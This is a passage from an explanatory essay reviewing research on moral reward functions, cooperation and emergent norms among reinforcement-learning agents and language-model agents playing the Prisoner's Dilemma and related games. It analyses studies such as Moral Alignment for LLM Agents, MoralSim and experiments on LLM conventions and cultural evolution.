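Only an equality majority kept the Selfish agent cooperating at a substantial rate. Tennant and colleagues explain that equality agents cooperated about 40 per cent of the time in this population, which must have driven the Selfish agent to do the same. (Tennant and colleagues gave both figures as nearly 50 per cent in the first version of the paper.)

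This explanation is incomplete. A selfish agent has no reason to match its partner's average rate of cooperation, because defecting earns 1 point more whatever the partner does. Utilitarian and kindness agents cooperated far more than equality agents did, yet the Selfish agent mostly defected in their populations.

A likelier cause is that equality agents retaliate. They get a reward of 1 if both players make the same move and 0 otherwise. If partners tend to repeat their last move, an equality agent does best by copying that move, which is tit for tat. None of the other pro-social rewards gives an agent a reason to retaliate.

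A partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to a Selfish agent. If equality agents cooperate with recent cooperators more often than with recent defectors, by a difference of *d*, then cooperating is worthwhile for the Selfish agent when 0.99 × 3*d* is more than 1, so *d* must be at least about 34 percentage points. Tennant and colleagues do not report how equality agents treated each kind of partner, so this is an inference from the reward.

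In the published algorithm, the future value that an agent adds to a reward depends on the move its partner has just made. Both players move at the same time, so an agent cannot change this value by defecting. The algorithm therefore never counts the losses from later retaliation against the defection that caused them.

Retaliation can still have an indirect effect. Equality agents defect on a Selfish agent while it mostly defects, which lowers its estimate for defecting, and cooperate with it while it mostly cooperates, which raises its estimate for cooperating. But when it happens to defect after a period of cooperation, it earns 4, and its estimate for defecting rises again. An agent that learned in this way would keep switching, which would fit both the rate of nearly 40 per cent and the unusually unstable cooperation in this population.

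The same feature of the algorithm may explain why Utilitarian agents had so little influence. Suppose all eight pick at random among agents that have just cooperated. A Selfish agent that always cooperates then competes with nine other reliable cooperators for each invitation, and gets about 0.8 invitations per episode. Including the game it chooses itself, it plays about 1.8 games at 3 points each, for a total of 5.4 points. If it always defects, it earns 4 points from the game it chooses and receives almost no invitations. Cooperating would clearly be better, but the Selfish agent learned to defect.

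Perhaps the Utilitarian agents did not pick their partners this way. But even if they did, the algorithm averages over all the games an agent plays in an episode, so extra games do not raise the estimated value of cooperating. The invitations that should reward cooperation may therefore have almost no effect on the network that decides whether to cooperate. In the 2019 study, widespread retaliation may have influenced the learners more than the invitations did.

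### A norm that led agents to seek out defectors

Deontological agents quickly learned to cooperate nearly always, but in the population where they were the majority, they tended to choose Anti-Utilitarian and aggression agents as partners, which repeatedly defected on them.

The norm explains this choice. A Deontological agent loses 5 points each time it breaks the norm. Since it makes 5 per cent of its moves at random, it accidentally defects in 2.5 per cent of games. With a recent cooperator, it can therefore expect to lose

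$$0.025 \times 5 = 0.125$$

points per game. With a recent defector it cannot break the norm at all. Its reward includes nothing else, so the network that picks partners learns to prefer defectors. The agent gives up a game payoff of 3 in order to avoid an average penalty of an eighth of a point.

The norm would also have allowed the agent to defect on such partners. In the 2023 study, this left an exact tie between two entries in a table. A neural network uses the same weights for both situations, so the penalty for defecting on cooperators probably made defecting look worse in general.

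Deontological agents earned less in the game than any other type. Anti-Utilitarian and aggression agents earned the most when Deontological agents were in the majority, although Anti-Utilitarian agents tried to avoid them because cooperative partners raise the total payoff. Tennant and colleagues call the Deontological agents' behaviour "self-sabotaging", though these agents did very well by the standard of their own reward.

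The selfish learners studied in 2019 also learned the norm of not defecting on cooperators, but as part of a strategy that included looking for cooperators and retaliating against defectors. Tennant and colleagues gave their agents only the prohibition. An agent can obey it by avoiding cooperators altogether, much as a person could avoid breaking promises by never making any.

This would probably change if the reward also included the agent's own payoff, with weight *w*. The agent could then expect about 3*w* − 0.125(1 − *w*) from picking and cooperating with a cooperator, and *w* from picking and defecting on a defector, so it should prefer the cooperator if *w* is more than about 0.06. Tennant and colleagues did not include such agents.

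### Whether partner choice prevents exploitation

When agents could choose their partners, the pro-social moral agents generally earned less in the game than the Selfish and anti-social agents over all 30,000 episodes. But Tennant and colleagues report no comparison with random pairing, so their results do not directly show whether choice reduced exploitation.

In the two most cooperative populations, one can estimate how often cooperators met defectors. If players cooperate 70 per cent of the time and the lower payoff in each game averages 1.5, both players cooperate in about 47 per cent of games, only one does in 45 per cent, and neither does in 8 per cent. If 11 of the 16 agents always cooperated, the other five always defected, and the program paired them at random, the figures would be 46, 46 and 8 per cent. The estimate relies on rounded numbers, but it suggests that choosing partners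 did little or nothing to protect cooperators.

Part of the reason is that agents cannot refuse a game. A Utilitarian agent may pick only cooperators, but a Selfish agent can still pick the Utilitarian agent and defect against it. Selfish agents often picked Deontological, kindness and Utilitarian agents. They also picked inequality agents, which benefit from cooperating with a defector because the two players' moves then differ.

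Defectors also kept their partners. In the population with a Selfish majority, most other types picked Selfish agents about as often as anyone else. Only the Malicious Deontological and aggression agents avoided them. In the 2019 study, defectors lost invitations because everyone wanted to play with cooperators. That pressure is weaker if many agents' rewards give them no reason to prefer cooperators.

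In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents choose which of their four neighbours to play with, and a game takes place only if both players agree. This rule would let moral agents refuse to play with an exploiter. With the payoffs used here, refusing would not earn them more, since a lone cooperator gets 0 anyway, but the exploiter would lose 4 points.

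But most moral rewards would give agents no reason to use this option. A kindness agent would accept every invitation, and a Deontological agent would be more likely to refuse cooperators. Partner choice can protect a moral agent only if its reward gives it a reason to avoid being exploited.

### One game, one move and fixed types

All these results come from a single game. They may not hold in the Stag Hunt or the Volunteer's Dilemma, where defecting is not always the better choice for a Selfish agent.

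Agents that remember only a single move also cannot tell a habitual defector from an agent that has just punished a defector, or a reliable cooperator from an agent that cooperated once to attract partners. A longer record still doesn't show why an agent defected, and it may not help by itself. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment with partner selection in which mutual cooperation did not differ significantly between shorter and longer histories when agents did not know their opponent's identity.

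The populations were also small. Each contained only one Selfish agent, except where Selfish agents were the majority, so the finding about equality agents depends on a single learner in each of 20 runs. Tennant and colleagues did not test a population without anti-social agents, or one in which moral agents had to deal only with Selfish ones.

Finally, agents could learn new behaviour, but each kept the same moral type throughout, and the program never replaced those that earned little. Selection would have made the Deontological agents rarer, since they earned the least, but all eight remained after 30,000 episodes. If agents could copy the reward functions of more successful neighbours, or if their owners replaced the ones that lost the most, a norm that leads its followers to choose defectors as partners would probably disappear.

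## Moral norms and reputation among language-model agents

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to continue text, first on vast collections of writing and then on examples of good answers. It can act as an agent if a program gives it a written description of a situation and carries out the action named in its reply. Unlike a Q-learner, which starts with a table of zeros, a language model has already learned from text about game theory, tit for tat and the duty to keep promises before it plays its first round.

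In any study of language-model agents, a model that cooperates may be drawing on what people have written about the Prisoner's Dilemma or about morality rather than learning from the game. Researchers can check this by renaming the actions or changing the payoffs. An agent that depends on familiar words should behave differently when the actions are renamed, and one that follows a habit should keep cooperating even when the payoffs no longer favour it.

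### Fine-tuning on moral rewards

Two years after the study of moral Q-learners, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used similar rewards in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* to fine-tune a language model, that is, to train a finished model further on a narrow task. They chose Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters, because many practical agents will have to run on cheap devices.

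The model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Every prompt included a grid of these payoffs, both players' previous moves, and an instruction to aim for the highest possible score. To make it harder for the model to recall the game, the researchers left out its name and called cooperating "action1" and defecting "action2".

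In each of 1,000 episodes, the model played five rounds against tit for tat, or three against a second model that was also learning. The model lost 6 points for any answer other than the two actions. Training then made answers with high rewards more likely. The table shows what the model learned against tit for tat, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Behaviour by the end of training |
|---|---|
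| Own payoff | defects |
| Deontological: lose 3 points for defecting on a partner that has just cooperated | almost never breaks the norm, and mostly cooperates in general |
| Utilitarian: both players' payoffs added together | cooperates, as does its partner |
| Own payoff plus the Deontological penalty | cooperates about half the time, but avoids breaking the norm |

The moral rewards therefore worked, even though the model was still prompted to maximise its own points. The selfish result is more surprising because, although Tennant and colleagues call constant defection an equilibrium against tit for tat, it earns only 1 point a round, while cooperating would earn 3. Training presumably credited each answer only with the points from its own round.

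The combined reward is the mixture of duty and self-interest that the 2023 study suggested for later work. It favours tit for tat, because the penalty of 3 points outweighs the 1 point gained by defecting on a cooperator. Two tit-for-tat players may not end up cooperating, which would explain why the model cooperated only half the time.

When two models learned together, the results were similar, with slightly more defection under the Utilitarian and combined rewards.

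Tennant and colleagues also tried to correct selfish models. They trained each model on its own payoff for 500 episodes and then on one of the two moral rewards for another 500. The models became more cooperative, but less cooperative than those given a moral reward from the start. Tennant and colleagues write that the retrained models later played much like the purely moral ones, but also report that they fell further short of both moral standards in tests.

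### A principle or a label

To test whether the models had learned something more general, the researchers had them play five games against an opponent that moved at random, with the actions renamed "action3" and "action4". Models with the Deontological reward almost never defected against an opponent that had cooperated in any of the games. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that always cooperates can never break the norm, and the Utilitarian models did just as well.

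The Utilitarian models failed in a game designed so that cooperating does not maximise the players' combined payoff. Each player earns 4 points if both defect, 1 if both cooperate, and nothing if their moves differ. With a random opponent, defecting earns the pair 4 points on average and cooperating only 1. The models still cooperated. They had learned to cooperate, which maximised the total in their training game, rather than to choose whichever move produced the highest total.

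Other tests in the paper's appendix suggest that the models had partly learned to choose a particular label. When Tennant and colleagues kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the selfish model looked moral and the moral models looked selfish, because each kept choosing its usual label. When they reversed the order of the rows and columns in the payoff grid, the selfish model again appeared more cooperative than the moral ones, apparently because it had learned to pick the action in a certain position.

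When a prompt mentioned a game but gave no payoffs, the Deontological model still tended to choose "action3". Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to choose the label with the lower number.

When a prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't give the payoffs, the models' choices moved closer to random. The same happened when the prompt described two flatmates deciding whether to clean. These results don't fit the simplest form of the recall objection, because naming the game should have helped models that relied on what they had read about it. Small models like this one seem to have learned their behaviour in training, but what they learned was tied to the form of the prompt.

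The models' existing dispositions may still have influenced their choices after a partner defected, when the Deontological reward favors neither cooperation nor defection. The Deontological model came to prefer cooperation in general during training, but in the tests it mostly defected after a partner's defection, and the norm doesn't explain this change.

### *Homo moralis*

A designer can also teach a preference through worked examples, without rewards. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds, with neutral labels such as LEFT and WEST in the training examples.

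Before any fine-tuning, the researchers tested GPT-4o with six sets of payoffs and compared it with 112 people from an earlier experiment. Depending on the payoffs, between 18 and 43 per cent of the people cooperated when moving first. GPT-4o cooperated between 94 and 100 per cent of the time, with no clear response to the payoffs, as one would expect from a habit. Describing the model as selfish or moral in the prompt did not make its behaviour consistent with either description.

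The newer reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, by contrast, almost never cooperated in this game. All three models were presumably trained on much the same literature about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so their later training must also affect how they play.

Lu and colleagues took their moral preference from an economic theory of *homo moralis*, an agent that asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does. The agent maximises

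$$u = (1-\kappa)\,E + \kappa\,K$$

where *E* is the payoff it expects given its beliefs about the other player, *K* is the payoff it would get if the other player used the same strategy, and *κ* is the weight on this Kantian part. With *κ* at 0.5, the researchers calculated the best strategy for 400 different sets of payoffs. They then trained GPT-4o to reproduce the reasoning and the answer. A second version learned from 400 examples with *κ* at 0, which represents pure self-interest.

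This preference sometimes conflicts with a norm against defecting on cooperators. Suppose that mutual cooperation earns each player 45 and mutual defection earns each 15, while a lone defector earns 90 and a lone cooperator 10. Each player is equally likely to move first or second. If everyone returned cooperation, everyone would earn 45. If everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, each player would earn 10 half the time and 90 the other half, an average of 50. The Kantian part of the formula therefore favours exploiting a cooperator.

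With these payoffs, the moral version of GPT-4o returned cooperation only 32 per cent of the time, but it always returned cooperation when the payoffs were 55 for mutual cooperation and 20 for mutual defection. Its choices had come to depend on the payoffs, which is good evidence that it no longer simply followed its old habit.

But it did not follow the formula exactly. In the second case, the formula still favours defecting on a cooperator if the agent expects more than about 29 per cent of first movers to cooperate, and the model put this figure at 90 per cent. It was more cooperative than its intended preference allows, perhaps because some of the original habit remained. Estimates that Lu and colleagues fitted to the models' choices fit this explanation:

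| | Untuned GPT-4o | Moral version | Value assumed in its training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Kantian part (*κ*) | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| Dislike of earning more than the other player | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0 |

As intended, the self-interested version never returned cooperation, but it always cooperated when moving first, even when its stated beliefs made this a mistake. Lu and colleagues suspect that their examples contained too many cases where cooperating first was best. Like Gemma, the model had learned a pattern in its training data that was not part of the preference.

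The training also affected behaviour outside such games. In one test, GPT-4o and its two fine-tuned versions set prices for competing firms under instructions that implicitly encouraged collusion. Untuned GPT-4o set the highest prices and the moral version the lowest, though these were still above the competitive price.

### From games to written dilemmas

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, object that both of these methods had been limited to games, and that Tennant and colleagues' test games were too similar to the training game to show that a moral framework had carried over. They used 680 written two-choice dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned through every dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and An and Du used its choices as the correct answers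 for each framework.

An and Du then trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, one for each framework. A copy gained 3 points for choosing its framework's action and lost 1 for choosing the other. It could also gain up to 2 points if its reasoning used words typical of the framework. They trained the copies on 119 dilemmas on which the frameworks disagreed and tested them on 50 others, in prompts that didn't mention any framework.

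| Framework | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The Deontological score had risen by 0.45 at its peak, halfway through training, but it fell afterwards. An and Du chose the peak using the test dilemmas themselves, so the figure is probably too favourable.

An and Du calculated how often a model chose each framework's preferred action, then converted the three frequencies into scores that add up to 1, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers. The conversion formula can magnify small differences. Since two frequencies can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, the Utilitarian result limits how much the formula can compress differences. Given that limit, the Deontological model chose deontological actions at most about 22 percentage points more often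 than utilitarian ones.

The recall objection applies differently here, because the test dilemmas were new to the model and it could not have memorised their answers during this training. But "deontological" meant whatever Claude Sonnet 4 produced when told to reason like a deontologist, so the smaller model learned to imitate Claude's knowledge of moral philosophy. This may be enough for a designer who wants an agent to apply a familiar theory, but it doesn't show that the agent could work out a norm from the consequences of its actions.

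### What models do when morality costs them

Most people use models that nobody has fine-tuned on a particular norm. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested nine such models with MoralSim, a set of repeated games in which the moral choice earns less. The games are a Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, in which two players decide how much to pay into a common fund.

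Each game had a neutral version and three versions with moral stories. In one story, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, rival firms can pollute to save money. In the third, two companies that train language models can violate their users' privacy. If there are 100 new users in a month, each company gets 50 when both respect privacy. A company that alone violates privacy gets 75 and leaves its rival 25, and if both do so, a scandal leaves each with 30. Violating privacy therefore gains a company 25 users if its rival respects privacy and 5 if its rival violates it too.

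The opponent either always cooperated or always defected. In half of the set-ups, the game ended early if the model's payoff fell too low. The researchers gave the models no explicit goal. The table shows how often the models cooperated (or, in the public goods game, the share of their money they contributed) and how closely their moves matched the opponent's previous move.

| Model | Cooperation, neutral version | Cooperation, moral stories | Match with opponent, moral stories |
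|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 55.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 55.6% |

None of the nine models followed the norm consistently. They all date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer models have replaced them, so these percentages may not apply to current systems.

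The scores also depend on which norm is used. Backmann and colleagues count every act of cooperation as moral, even with an opponent that always defects. An agent that played tit for tat would cooperate with one opponent and not the other, so it would score about 50 per cent on cooperation and close to 100 per cent on matching. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to this pattern, so its score of 55.8 per cent may reflect a norm of conditional cooperation more than a weak commitment to morality. GPT-4o-mini cooperated more but hardly responded to what its opponent did.

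Conditional cooperation is easier to defend in the contract story than in the privacy story. A partner who has broken a contract may have lost the right to honest reports, but a company that violates privacy because its rival does harms users who have done nothing wrong. Yet most models cooperated most in the contract story and least in the privacy story. Backmann and colleagues suggest that it mattered whether the players were partners or competitors.

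The models also cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game, and less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game. The difference between the two games arises partly because players in the public goods game can contribute some of their money, while players in the Prisoner's Dilemma must either cooperate or defect.

The models appear to have drawn on what they already knew about contracts, pollution and privacy. Adding a moral story to the neutral version more than tripled GPT-4o's cooperation, whereas rewording the prompts for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 without changing the story changed cooperation by only about 2 percentage points on average.

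This need not be a fault in a norm given in advance. People also learn many norms by being told about them, and a model that gives up payoff to protect users' privacy is following the norm wherever it comes from. But such behaviour can be hard to predict from one setting to the next. GPT-4o cooperated in only 20 per cent of cases in MoralSim's neutral games, but 97 per cent of the time as first mover in Lu and colleagues' tests, which also had no moral story. The two studies used different rules, opponents and answer formats, and it's unclear which of these caused the difference.

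### Conventions without a designer

Recall is a more serious problem for claims that a norm has emerged, because a population may only appear to develop a rule that every agent already knew. One way to reduce the problem is to study arbitrary conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model agree on a letter of the alphabet.

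In each interaction, the program paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five interactions, but nobody told it that it belonged to a larger population. The model's weights never changed, so agents adapted only through their record of those five interactions.

All four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama) converged on a single letter. Three of them did so within about 15 rounds, where a round gives the whole population a turn. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The mechanism resembles the one among Sen and Airiau's learners, where a small accidental majority grows because agents do better by matching it. In a version with only two letters, one Llama model repeated a successful letter 99 per cent of the time and switched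 after a failure 97 per cent of the time.

The letters had no moral meaning and no letter earned a higher reward than another, so there was no correct answer for the agents to recall. But when the whole alphabet was available, populations always settled on A, because individual agents already preferred it.

Ashery and colleagues also found a bias that didn't show in an agent's first choice. Given the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no record of earlier rounds chose each about half of the time. After it had played M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 85 per cent of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. An agent that attended only to successes and failures would have treated the two cases alike. Small differences of this kind accumulated, and populations came to favour M.

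This is the clearest renaming test among these studies. It shows that a model's earlier training can influence an emergent convention even if each agent seems unbiased when tested alone.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and on which letter was already in place. In Llama 3.1 populations, the weaker convention collapsed without any such agents. Experiments with people had suggested a threshold of about 25 per cent.

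An agent gives up nothing by adopting the common letter, so the experiment shows that language models can establish a convention, but not that they can sustain a norm when breaking it would benefit them.

### Generosity over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a repeated donation game in which agents are tempted to keep their units rather than give them away. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, the program pairs them, and one member of each pair decides how much to give. The other receives twice that amount. The agents take turns as donors, but they never meet the same partner again, so they can't repay each other directly. If all donors always gave everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units.

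Before the first round, each agent writes down a strategy in a sentence. After the last round, the half of the agents with the most units survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, write modified versions of the strategies, and join the next generation. Strategies are fixed within a generation, so this is a model of selection among static policies. In most such models mutations are random, but here a language model writes them.

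Donors learn what share of its units the recipient gave away in the previous round, what the agent who received that gift had given the round before, and so on, up to three steps back. The designers supplied no labels for "good" and "bad" and no assessment rule.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times for each of three models, all since superseded. Over the generations, donations rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined with GPT-4o. Claude's cooperation developed in only three of the five runs, although Vallinder and Hughes describe it as reliable. The first generation gave away between 50 and 54 per cent on average in those three runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation depends on a threshold of initial generosity, as in a Stag Hunt, but five runs are too few to locate it.

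They also report that Claude's strategies came to use information about how recipients' own recipients had behaved. That information would allow an assessment rule such as stern judging, which excuses an agent for refusing to help a bad one. The strategy they print from the tenth generation works differently. It sets the donation mainly by how much the recipient last gave, adds a smaller amount if that agent's own recipient had been generous, and cuts the donation if the recipient gave less than 24 per cent. A recipient who had refused to help a miser would be treated as a miser too. In this respect the strategy resembles image scoring with percentages. (It also raises donations in the last 14 per cent of rounds, although no agent knows when the game will end.)

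Claude's cooperation increased less when donors could see only the most recent gift, so the longer record helped, perhaps simply by showing agents how generous the population was.

In another version, donors could give up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude populations ended up richer on average and Gemini populations poorer. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters, but Claude agents did so in only 0.06 per cent, a handful of cases across all five runs. Punishment this rare is very unlikely to have made Claude agents more generous. The possibility of being punished may have deterred them from giving little, or the difference may be due to chance.

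It is hard to say whether these norms emerged through selection. When Vallinder and Hughes changed the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 and to 3, the three models still behaved in their characteristic ways. The results therefore don't depend on one familiar set of numbers, but a fixed tendency in each model towards generosity or caution would produce the same consistency. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that some games may be more common in one model's training data than in another's.

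They also noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If that pattern is real, cooperation could rise even when selection doesn't favour it, because each new agent adds some generosity of its own. To test this, they propose comparing the strategies new agents write while keeping the rest of the population fixed.
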